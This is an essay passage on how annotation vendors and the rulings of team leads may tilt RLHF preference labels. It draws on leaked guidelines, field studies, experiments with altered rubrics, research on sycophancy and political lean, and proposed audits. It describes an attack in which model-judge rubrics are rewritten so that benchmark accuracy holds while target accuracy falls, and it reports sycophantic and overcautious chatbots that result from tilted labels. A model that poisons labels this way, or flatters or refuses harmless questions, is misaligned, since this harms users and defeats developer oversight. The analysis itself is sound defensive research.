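A manager's ruling in such a company would carry the client's authority even if the client hadn't made it, and annotators who never speak to the client couldn't tell the difference. But the study is also evidence against the idea that vendors routinely push their own views, because these managers were trying hard to find out what the client wanted. They would be more likely to shift annotators' labels in the same direction by guessing wrong. For example, a team lead who assumes that a chatbot company wants happy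 users might tell annotators to choose the friendly reply to the debtor, believing that this is what the client wants.

The study is limited as evidence about preference data because it concerns image labels at two companies that hire people from vulnerable groups. The researchers chose firms with traditional hierarchies partly because decisions would be easier to trace there, so they were likely to find top-down decision-making. Non-disclosure agreements also prevented them from reporting confidential details about clients.

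*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at a vendor in Argentina. *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power operates.

Many of the documents presented a client's view as fact. A Venezuelan worker called Gonzalo labeled hateful posts for a client whose examples were simpler than the real posts he had to classify. He said the client would not treat a call to "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and marked workers wrong when they departed from its view. Miceli and Posada argue that poverty and dependence on this work leave people like him little choice but to follow such instructions.

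One client wrote in its instructions, "We value your individual opinion," but ended the same passage with the warning that "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this client asked for descriptive labels but enforced them like prescriptive ones. An annotator in that position has reason to give the opinion he thinks the client already holds.

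The Argentine vendor had far more influence over how instructions were interpreted than the platform workers did. Its project managers and team leaders wrote instructions jointly with its largest client, then answered the annotators' questions about them. The annotators' concerns went through the same managers and hardly ever reached clients. These few people would be well placed to steer labels, although Miceli and Posada don't report that any of them did.

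Workers can also create a shared interpretation themselves. Some workers on the Venezuelan platforms wrote guides for their colleagues on how to understand the tasks and answer them efficiently. If many people relied on one of these guides, its author's interpretation could spread through a project without approval from the client or the platform.

Other evidence suggests that many projects train people too poorly to give them a common view. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Both organizations campaign for better conditions, so they had an interest in these findings. Projects like these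 might have more individual noise and less shared tilt than the worked example assumes, although poorly trained people who are short of time may rely even more on the few worked examples they have seen.

### Guidelines that reached the press

Field researchers usually promise to keep clients anonymous, so information on what annotators for well-known chatbots have to look for comes mainly from leaks.

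In February 2025 Business Insider described a training document that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required new tutors to review before they rated replies by its chatbot, Grok. Its reporter had seen internal documents and talked to seven current and former employees. xAI told the tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It gave them ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and a series of sample replies, each of which it had rated as an excellent example of what Grok should be or a violation of its principles.

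The samples showed how xAI wanted the principles applied. In one, a user asked whether it was possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes, then added that the effects might differ from those of racism against marginalized groups because of historical and continuing differences in power. xAI called this a violation because the addition weakened what should have been "a hard yes". Someone else could apply the same principle, "be unbiased", and approve the reply for giving context, so a person who read only the ten principles could not have predicted the rating. Not every sample leaned to the right. xAI also praised a reply that called the "one-drop rule", under which any Black ancestor made a person Black, antiquated and overly simplistic.

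Four workers felt that the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs. Only one thought that xAI had designed it to filter out people with left-leaning views, which would skew who did the work as well as the instructions they received. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The tutors seem to have been largely xAI's own staff, since Business Insider describes them as joining the company. The case therefore shows how onboarding can convey a political direction, but it does not appear to involve choices made by an outside vendor.

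In September 2025 Politico compared two versions of the guidelines that about 200 annotators used to evaluate Apple's models. The annotators worked at the Barcelona office of a vendor, the translation and data company TransPerfect. The older version dated from 2024, and Apple issued the newer one in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. The table draws on summaries of Politico's findings by AppleInsider and in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

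| Subject | 2024 version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance and systemic racism | Covered in the text | Removed, with a note that discrimination is harmful |
| Topics listed as sensitive | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | Also diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
| The word "radical" in politics | Classed as discriminatory | Classed as inflammatory |
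| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

Both companies denied the report. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said it regularly updates the sensitive topics on which vendors evaluate its models. TransPerfect also called the claims completely false, but did not specify which claims it meant. It said it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year and that none had changed any policy.

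AppleInsider thought Politico had made routine maintenance look sinister. It explained that annotators should look for more care, context and evidence in replies on topics marked controversial, but are not told which side to favor. According to 9to5Mac, the new version also gave more detail on handling questions about Trump but did not change how the model should ultimately behave toward him. On these accounts, the guidelines quite possibly changed without a change in policy. Politico compared the instructions, and neither summary reports any measurement of whether annotators' labels changed.

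But a change that doesn't alter the policy can still shift labels. An annotator who had relied on the removed section about intolerance would now have to decide for himself what counted as intolerant, or ask a team lead. The vendor's staff are therefore likely to be the first to settle cases that the deleted definition used to cover. With more than 70 updates a year, or more than one a week, a client can sincerely call each one a clarification without anyone having checked their combined effect.

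The most recent leaks concern OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for 404 Media, is based on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real user messages. Contractors read a user's message, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies by ChatGPT. They use a scale from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the report. The materials show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, to avoid presenting itself as human and to use fewer emojis, after complaints that an earlier model, GPT-4o, flattered its users.

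One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The guidance against sycophancy would help an annotator with the debt pair, because one of the replies praises a mistaken plan. It would not settle a harder case in which both replies correct the user but one first reassures her for two sentences. The appropriate amount of warmth depends on the reader, and a reviewer's view of it could matter a good deal across hundreds of contractors.

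Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, adds that some of these projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Two of the contractors he interviewed worked for Mercor. Some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use. They are instructed not to tell a colleague why they suspect it, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

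This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it means that some reviewers have criteria that the people they review cannot read. Cox reports that contractors have lost their jobs over such findings. Reviewers seek second opinions in Slack channels by posting an example with the question "Is this AI?", and the answer is usually yes. People may post only the obvious cases, but members of such a channel can also learn from each other to see the same signs everywhere, just as Sherif's groups came to agree on how far the light had moved.

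### Who set the direction

In each of these leaks, the direction seems to have come from the developer, so these are cases of specification, even if the content is contentious. xAI wrote its own training document, Apple issued the March guidelines, and OpenAI wanted less flattery.

None of these papers, field studies or news reports documents a vendor that steered preference labels for its own purposes. This is limited evidence that no vendor has done so, because none of the researchers or reporters was looking for such a case. Miceli and her colleagues were studying labor and power, and the journalists were interested in politics and privacy at famous companies. An outsider would also find very little trace of a vendor's unwritten rulings.

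A better reason to think steering is uncommon is that vendors have a lot to lose by it. The Argentine company took on the gas station project as a trial, competing with other firms to win a large client, and its staff wanted to please that client in every detail. A vendor caught promoting its own politics would risk the contract and probably its reputation with other buyers. But this pressure gives a vendor no reason to avoid a tilt that the client would like, or that its managers wrongly think the client would like.

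The preference for copied summaries remains the closest case to a tilt produced by a vendor. It involved real preference data, a tilt that the client neither wanted nor noticed in time, and a quality system in which the vendor's trusted annotators largely decided which answers counted as right. But Scale had no apparent interest in copied summaries, and the gap in OpenAI's instructions may have caused the problem on its own. The case is good evidence that drift happens, but not evidence of whether anyone intended it.

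A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose replies at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating replies too. The contractor was probably right about clear pairs. If one annotator in a hundred always chose the worse reply and the rest were right 95% of the time, average accuracy would fall only to about 94%. Gold items could identify the saboteur, and majority voting would overrule most of the bad labels. Neither method works against a ruling that annotators share on open pairs.

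### Whether workers would notice and speak out

Steering would be hard to hide, which may be why no case has come to light. A vendor would have to involve hundreds of annotators, many of them underpaid and unhappy, and any of them could contact a journalist. People at xAI have talked to Business Insider, and contractors on OpenAI's projects have talked to 404 Media, although they needed anonymity to do so. In *This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026), an annotator at a Spanish outsourcing firm that works for Apple describes productivity targets, pay discrimination and her colleagues' resistance.

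The arithmetic supports this objection when everyone can recognize the problem. If each of 200 annotators independently has a 1% chance of exposing an objectionable instruction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and with thousands of annotators it is close to certain.

The result depends heavily on how many people see something worth exposing. If the instruction seems so ordinary that each person has only a 0.1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one of 200 annotators does so drops to 18%. If only five managers know that a ruling has a hidden purpose, and each has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a large workforce offers little protection against a ruling that most annotators consider reasonable.

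The instructions that leaked were easy to recognize. "Woke ideology", for example, is a political phrase that a reporter can quote from a company document. A ruling such as "When the guidelines permit either reply, choose the kinder one" would not interest a newspaper. An annotator who disliked it would probably consider it a matter of taste, and would have no document to pass on if it was given in a meeting. Even in Apple's case, the news came from comparing two versions. Someone who received the changes over many months, among dozens of other updates, might not have seen a pattern.

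Annotators would also have to know that the client had not approved the ruling. AppleInsider reports that TransPerfect's annotators were not supposed to know they were working for Apple, though they had enough clues to guess. Ali, in Sofia, had never asked what the car photographs were for. People in this position cannot easily tell a client's instruction from one the vendor invented, so they could follow a concealed direction for years without suspecting there was anything to report.

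Annotators who notice a problem may have nobody to tell who can act on it. Ziegler and colleagues describe a programming error that reversed the training signal of a model meant to write cheerful text. OpenAI had told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggest that letting any annotator halt the process could have prevented it. If annotators could not stop such an obvious failure, a doubt about two sentences of reassurance is unlikely to reach anyone who can act on it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out that non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from going outside the company, and Miceli and Posada found that complaints made inside it rarely reached clients.

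Press exposure can also come too late to affect a model's training. Politico's report appeared about six months after Apple's March guidelines. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, the vendor delivers all its data in six weeks, so the client might already have trained and released a model by the time a story appeared.

The objection is still serious for some kinds of steering. A vendor that wanted to tilt labels on many political subjects would need a long series of rulings that training leads and reviewers applied consistently. Some of those people would disagree with the politics, and the rulings would form a visible pattern. A single ruling on tone, or on one obscure subject, involves fewer people and gives them less reason to object.

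## What models learn from shifted labels

An unreported ruling matters only if it changes the model. OpenAI's 2019 summarizer learned its annotators' preference for copied sentences, but the small chatbots that Buyl and colleagues trained ended up no closer to the annotators' priorities than before. Neither project compared labels made under different instructions. To test whether a shift in the labels carries over to the model, researchers need to label the same pairs under two sets of instructions, train the same model on each set of labels, and compare the two trained models.

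### An experiment with an altered rubric

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, ran this experiment with a language model in place of the annotators. Their judge, the open model Qwen3-14B, read a rubric and two replies and chose the better reply. The researchers changed only the wording of the rubric. They measured accuracy by how often the judge agreed with human labels from five public datasets.

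Each test used benchmark pairs, which represented the material on which a developer checks a judge before using it, and target pairs, which represented the material the judge then labels unchecked. The researchers looked for rubrics that preserved accuracy on the benchmark but lowered it on the target, so their results show what a determined editor could achieve, not what usually happens when someone rewrites a rubric. They calculated the final figures from 1,000 pairs of each kind that they had not used to choose the rubrics.

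| Target pairs | Benchmark accuracy, original and altered rubric | Target accuracy, original and altered rubric | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world requests (helpfulness) | 72.8%, 73.2% | 61.9%, 52.4% | 9.5 points |
| Creative writing (helpfulness) | 72.8%, 72.1% | 59.1%, 54.5% | 4.6 points |
| RMB dataset (harmlessness) | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 54.7% | 27.9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (harmlessness) | 67.4%, 69.1% | 69.8%, 62.7% | 7.1 points |

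Benchmark scores rose slightly in three tests and fell by 0.7 points in the fourth. On the RMB pairs, the judge went from agreeing with people on about five-sixths of them to doing little better than chance, a drop that a developer watching only the benchmark would have missed.

Without further changes, the altered rubrics also lowered target accuracy in all four tests for two judges they were not designed for, Google's Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. On the RMB pairs, accuracy fell by 21.7 points for Gemma and 18.8 points for DeepSeek. The drops were therefore mostly due to the rubrics' wording rather than a quirk of one model.

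Reading the rubrics would not have exposed the problem. In blind comparisons, human readers and two language models preferred the altered rubrics to the originals. Each comparison had only 30 evaluations, so the size of this preference is uncertain, but the altered rubrics clearly did not look careless or confusing.

One comparison condition is closer to drift than to deliberate steering. When the researchers tuned a rubric for the benchmark alone, accuracy on the target fell by 0.9, 1.5 and 4.7 points in three tests and rose by 2.4 points in the fourth. Someone who improves a rubric in good faith on the cases they have can therefore make it worse on others, although deliberate steering did more damage in every test.

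To test whether the altered rubric affected trained models, the researchers had the judge label 20,000 pairs from each dataset under the original rubric and again under the altered one. They then trained copies of the same chatbot on the two sets of labels using direct preference optimization, which learns from chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two chatbots' replies to new prompts. If the rubric had made no difference, each chatbot should have won about half the time.

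When the researchers trained and tested on target material, the chatbot trained on the altered labels won 40.2% of comparisons on real-world requests and 41.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF. DeepSeek-V3 judged these comparisons and had also rewritten the rubrics, so it was not fully independent, but two separate reward models gave similar results. The chatbots trained on altered labels were often no better than the starting model, and sometimes worse.

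Chatbots trained only on benchmark pairs also got worse, even though the altered rubric had not lowered accuracy on those pairs. They won 43.1% of comparisons in the helpfulness test and 33.7% in the harmlessness test. The likely reason is that equally accurate sets of labels can still differ. Two sets that are each 73% accurate can disagree on up to 54% of pairs if their errors fall on different pairs. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the errors all favor the same kind of reply.

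In the paper's case studies, the altered helpfulness rubric gave more weight to brevity, and the chatbot trained on its labels gave a one-word answer where a short explanation would have been better. The altered harmlessness rubric favored saying as little as possible, and the chatbot refused to answer harmless questions. Brevity and caution are reasonable to value, like kindness in the worked example, but giving them too much weight caused harm.

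Ding and colleagues also tried standard safeguards. Taking the majority vote of the three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points of lost accuracy. Voting does little when each judge is close to guessing, so this small recovery is weaker evidence of a shared tilt than it seems. Even if the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have recovered only about 4 to 5 points. The judges must have shared many errors, but they may have shared some under the original rubric too. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark helped more, cutting the loss to 4.3, 2.5 and 4.8 points in three tests, but the full 27.9-point loss on RMB remained.

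### From model judges to human annotators

The second half of this experiment applies almost unchanged to human annotators. A training algorithm receives a pair of replies and a choice between them, so the same choices produce the same model whether a person or a machine made them. If a vendor's annotators shifted their labels as these judges did, a model trained on those labels should shift too.

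The ruling in the worked example changed about 8% of the labels in a batch. The 9.5-point loss on real-world requests means the altered rubric changed at least 9.5% of the target labels, and probably more, since some changes would have corrected errors. A shift not much larger than the ruling's may therefore be enough to produce a visibly different chatbot.

The first half of the experiment is harder to apply to human annotators. A model judge reads the rubric afresh for each pair, with no earlier instructions to remember and no colleagues to ask. People might ignore a change of emphasis that a model would follow, although the guideline group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues followed its instructions very closely. Annotators also learn from meetings and feedback, but Ding and colleagues changed only the written rubric.

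A vendor using human annotators would find it much harder to be this precise. The researchers could test up to 30 rubrics per setting by rerunning the judge on thousands of pairs. The vendor would have to pay annotators to relabel the same pairs under each version of the rubric, and they would surely notice that the instructions kept changing.

The experiment also differs from the worked example in what counts as an error. Its target pairs had human labels, so the altered rubrics made the judge measurably wrong, and a developer could have caught this by checking some of those pairs. When annotators follow a ruling on open pairs, every label remains permissible, so accuracy cannot fall. Ding and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a directional shift in labels reaches the model, but only indirect evidence about shifts that stay within the guidelines.

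### Agreement with the user

Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from existing labels and models. The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analyzed human preference data. It also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Its main result, as summarized by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, was that people were more likely to prefer replies that agreed with the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

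This is a correlation, since nobody varied how the annotators had learned to judge. Agreeable replies may have had some other appealing quality that the controls missed. Still, the finding suggests that annotators can favor agreement without a vendor telling them to, which would make it easy for them to accept a ruling that favors it.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why annotators might do this. A reply that affirms the user may seem more supportive, or the annotator may share the user's mistake. For example, an annotator who also believes that paying off the smallest debt first saves the most interest would consider the agreeable reply correct. The researchers conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies. If so, hiring separate annotators would reduce it, but would not help against a ruling that all of them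 had learned.

#### Tracing preferences to training data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to trace reward models' unwanted preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy back to the data. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite replies to have more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority of three human judgments on each pair.

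All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one reply contained jargon, that reply was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, a very slight imbalance. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time, because the models chose jargon much more often than people did. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

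Reward models may therefore turn a slight imbalance in labels into a strong preference. But this part of the study cannot establish that the imbalance was the cause, and the pattern did not hold for every feature. People had chosen replies with lists 65.5% of the time in the training sample, and the reward models chose them 89.5% of the time on the rewritten pairs. People favored lists about as strongly as the models did on those same pairs, so the higher rate does not show that the models exaggerated people's preference. People, like the models, seem to respond more to a feature when little else differs.

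The researchers then got better evidence of cause by changing the data. They added pairs in which a reply with extra jargon, vagueness or another such feature always lost, and trained the reward models further. The average gap between the models' preference for these features and people's preference fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. A consistent shift in the labels had again changed model preferences with almost no effect on a general benchmark, although this shift was meant to help.

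The extra training did not help with sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap, raising the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 40.6% to 44.4%. One could argue that this was an improvement because people like flattery too much. Whether it was a correction or a new bias depends on whose standard the developer wants the models to follow.

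#### How training can amplify agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training on preferences makes a chatbot more sycophantic. When a message contains a mistake, a reward for agreeing can come only from pairs in which one reply accepts the mistake and the other corrects it. The researchers average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeable reply in these pairs. If the reward model can represent the preferences accurately, a positive average means that agreeable replies get higher scores on average. Gentle training will then make the chatbot agree more often. Stronger training can have a different effect, because a few agreeable replies with extremely high scores may come to dominate.

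The average log-odds and a simple vote count can favor different replies. Suppose annotators compare ten such pairs of replies to the same message. In nine pairs, 60% of them prefer the agreeable reply. In the tenth, the agreeable reply is so bad that only 1% prefer it. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds is about −0.1, so the reward slightly favors correction. A client that counted votes would wrongly expect training to favor agreement.

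The effect of shifted labels also depends on the starting model. If the model already corrects a given mistake nearly every time, training has very few agreeable replies to reinforce. The effect is largest on questions where the model sometimes corrects the mistake and sometimes agrees with it. This may explain some of why annotators' preferences reached the model in some projects but mostly did not in others.

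The researchers tested part of the theory on factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeable replies scored higher on average.

They then made a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where rewards favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Because the researchers varied only the number of replies, this is experimental evidence that a biased reward can change behavior in the predicted direction. But they did not vary the human labels, so the claim that annotators caused the bias in the reward models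 rests on the theory and on earlier correlations.

The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. This correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeable replies, so it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer could use a similar penalty against another bias in the labels, but only after identifying which feature the labels favored.

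#### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it because the model had become too flattering. The company said that it had changed the feedback signal used in training and that the update had passed its tests before release. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

The feedback came from ChatGPT users rather than a vendor's annotators, so the case is not evidence about calibration sessions. It is also OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and outsiders have no second model trained on the old signal to compare. But the case does show that a large developer can miss a tilt before release, since OpenAI had far more resources for testing than most clients and discovered the problem only after the model was in use.

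### The political lean of reward models

Political lean is a harder case because reward models can acquire it without any political labels. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first used three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences to score 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, with instructions to keep them alike in style and length.

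All three reward models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was larger in the larger models, though they also differed in their training data. A client who saw only these results might conclude that the annotators were left-leaning or had been taught to label that way.

A second experiment greatly weakens this conclusion. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets that separate true statements from false ones, covering subjects such as school science and everyday facts. They removed the political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. A simple model based on word patterns suggested that style might explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three.

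The lean also depended on the subject. Both kinds of reward model favored left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labor unions, and right-leaning ones on taxes. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suggest that some of the variation may come from what models learn about politicized subjects during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text before any preference labels.

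Later work complicates the description of the left lean as well as its cause. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which does not fit the usual picture of a left-leaning model. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

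The two results can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two partisan statements got the higher score. Elle compared the spread of a model's scores across all the answers to a question with the spread of a group's choices. A reward model with no strong preference among the answers would tend to match a group whose members disagree, even if the model leaned slightly to one side. A vendor could present the same model as leaning or as representative by choosing between the two measures.

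### Other explanations for a political lean

Studies of finished chatbots find a left lean more often than studies of reward models do. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many of the chatbot studies and finds a mild to strong left lean in most leading models on highly polarized topics. Its title attributes the lean to alignment itself. If that is right, annotators who carefully followed a client's guidelines would produce the lean without the vendor adding anything. The lean would then be a form of specification, perhaps one the client had not expected.

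The lean may begin before anyone collects preferences. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models, which have had only pretraining, already gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though they generally leaned less to the left than conversational models. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work from 2023 in which base models started further right and moved left with later training. In both studies, later training is associated with a move to the left. That training includes much more than preference labels, so the comparison cannot show how much annotators contributed.

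*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how pretraining influences reward models, which usually start as copies of a language model. Earlier work had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

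In a study of ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

They then trained new reward models on the two base models with identical data and settings. The gap between the reward models was widest at the start and narrowed only during about the first third of training. More data helped, but it took about 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference, and even that did not close the gap with a third base model, Qwen. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, perhaps because that team deliberately preserved more of the base model.

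For a client investigating its vendor, bias in the finished reward model is therefore weak evidence of bias in the labels, because it may have come from the base model. The experiment also indicates that a vendor's influence is somewhat limited, since 10,000 pairs would probably leave much of a base model's general tendencies intact.

That limit should not reassure a client too much. The experiments used general collections of preference data, which presumably contained few choices between freedom and love. A reward model gets a much clearer signal when annotators apply one ruling consistently to a recognizable kind of pair. Christian and colleagues also measured preferences for achievement and relationships, not for the political left and right. The narrowing gap is also evidence that labels change the values a reward model starts with.

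#### Who is asking and who is labeling

Some of a chatbot's apparent political bias may be sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on political questions. All six leaned left when they had no information about the person asking. When that person was a conservative Republican, they shifted strongly to the right. This shift was eight times as large as the one in the other direction. The models that leaned furthest left at first also shifted the most.

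The paper takes this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and assume by default that the person testing them is on the left. But models that start further left also have more room to move right, and six models are too few to tell these explanations apart. Still, a ruling that favored agreeable replies could show up in an audit as a political lean, even if the ruling had no political purpose and the client could find no partisan instruction.

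The annotators' own opinions are another possible source of political lean. Researchers cannot tell from a finished dataset whether annotators already had that lean or learned it from a team lead. To separate the two, they could extend the calibration-session experiment proposed earlier by training reward models from the same base model on each group's labels. None of the studies of political lean described here did this, so they don't show how much of a model's lean comes from the way its annotators learned to judge.

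### When a model does the labeling

Developers increasingly get preference labels from language models, which is called AI feedback. Ding and colleagues say that many practical pipelines now rely on model judges because large-scale human labeling has become expensive, but they do not estimate what share of labels comes from models. People still do some of this work, as in OpenAI's large contractor projects.

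Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which might avoid inheriting annotators' biases. Evidence from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that such feedback could make sycophancy worse. Besides the reward models, they tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the more sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On the log-odds scale used earlier, that is a tilt of roughly 1.1 to 1.7, at least half as strong as the team lead's ruling in the worked example.

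Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible to flattery. The study also used only 100 opinionated, model-written questions in English and didn't test longer conversations. But the result shows how a model judge could introduce a shared bias that didn't come from any vendor's training. Agreement would be even less informative than it is with people, because a judge set to give its most likely answer will agree with itself almost perfectly.

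A model judge's interpretation comes from its own training, the rubric and the rest of its prompt, not from calibration sessions. A ruling that a team lead might have given aloud is instead written in a file, and anyone who can edit that file could shift the labels.

This lets clients compare two versions of a rubric line by line and have the judge label the same pairs under both for little money. Human annotators would remember the first round and want to be paid for the second. But access to the text is not enough, since the readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues preferred the rubrics that caused the damage. Clients also have to check how each version changes labels on the kinds of pairs they care about.

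An altered rubric could also spread faster than a ruling does among human annotators, because it applies to every label made after someone saves it. A model judge is unlikely to complain to a colleague or call a reporter, as some of xAI's tutors and OpenAI's contractors did. The number of people who would have to cooperate, or at least not object, could fall from hundreds to one.

Calibration sessions would still matter for the small group of people whose labels are used to check the judge. Suppose a session has taught them to prefer the kinder reply in open cases. A judge that prefers the correction will then appear inaccurate, and a careful developer may revise the rubric until the judge agrees with the group. The developer would have written the session's ruling into the rubric without knowing about it, and the judge would apply it to every pair it labeled.

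## Audits that could reveal a shared tilt

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels set aside before training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this test cannot reveal a bias if the same group of raters made both sets of labels. A judge tuned to match raters who attended the same calibration session has the same weakness. An audit needs information that the trained workforce did not supply, such as labels from people who never heard the session's rulings, or labels made before a ruling.

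### Relabeling from the written guidelines

The most direct check is to have other people label the same pairs. The client picks a sample that the vendor has already labeled and hires annotators of similar skill who have never worked on the project. It gives them only the guidelines that were in force when the vendor labeled the sample. They work alone, with no training lead or chat channel.

The client then compares how often the new annotators agree with the vendor's annotators and how often the vendor's annotators agree with each other. If the first rate is lower, as in the worked example (82.4% against 88.8%), that suggests the vendor's annotators are following an unwritten ruling. The client should also check whether the disagreements run in one direction. A consistent lean in the vendor's labels suggests that its annotators have learned something the guidelines leave out, while scattered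 disagreements suggest noise.

This applies Krippendorff's replicability standard. He requires that another team be able to repeat the training, and this extends to any understandings the coders came to share during development and the qualifications they were selected for. To find the source of a gap, a client could therefore hire two new groups. One would get only the guidelines, and the other would also get every worked example, practice task and clarification that the vendor can produce. If only the second group matches the vendor's labels, the extra documents explain the gap and the client can read them. If neither group does, the cause is probably something nobody wrote down.

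Some evidence suggests that relabeling can pick up small differences. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit that measures which traits preference labels favor, on a scale from −1 to 1. They applied it to 10,000 pairs that experts, non-experts and the model GPT-4 Turbo all labeled. The preference for longer replies was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Two samples from the same kind of human annotator never differed by more than 0.02 on any trait, so the gap between experts and non-experts was unlikely to be due to chance.

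But nobody had given the experts a secret ruling. The researchers suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. A client that used less expert people to relabel the data and save money could mistake this kind of gap for a tilt among the vendor's annotators.

The new group may also have its own tilt. Krippendorff warns that two coders may be too few to represent everyone who will have to understand the results, and that coders with a vested interest in the outcome can inflate agreement. A rival vendor that supplied the new annotators would have an interest in finding fault. Several small groups from different sources are therefore better than one large one, because a gap that appears against all of them is hard to attribute to any one group's tilt. Language models would be cheaper, but they can share errors, as the failed vote among three of them showed.

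### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose a ruling has raised the share of open pairs in which annotators pick the kinder reply from 50% to 60%. The client wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift this large (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift (a 5% significance level).

If each group labels n open pairs, the difference between their shares varies by chance with a standard error of √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n). The true difference has to be about 2.80 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Solving for n gives

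n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 pairs per group

If open pairs are only 2% of the data, a random sample needs about 19,000 pairs per group to contain 385 of them. Even that works only if the client can identify the open pairs afterward. Otherwise it has to compare the groups on all pairs, where a ten-point shift on 2% of them moves the overall figure by only 0.2 points.

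| What the client compares | Shift | Pairs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Open pairs only, strong ruling | 50% to 90% | 17 |
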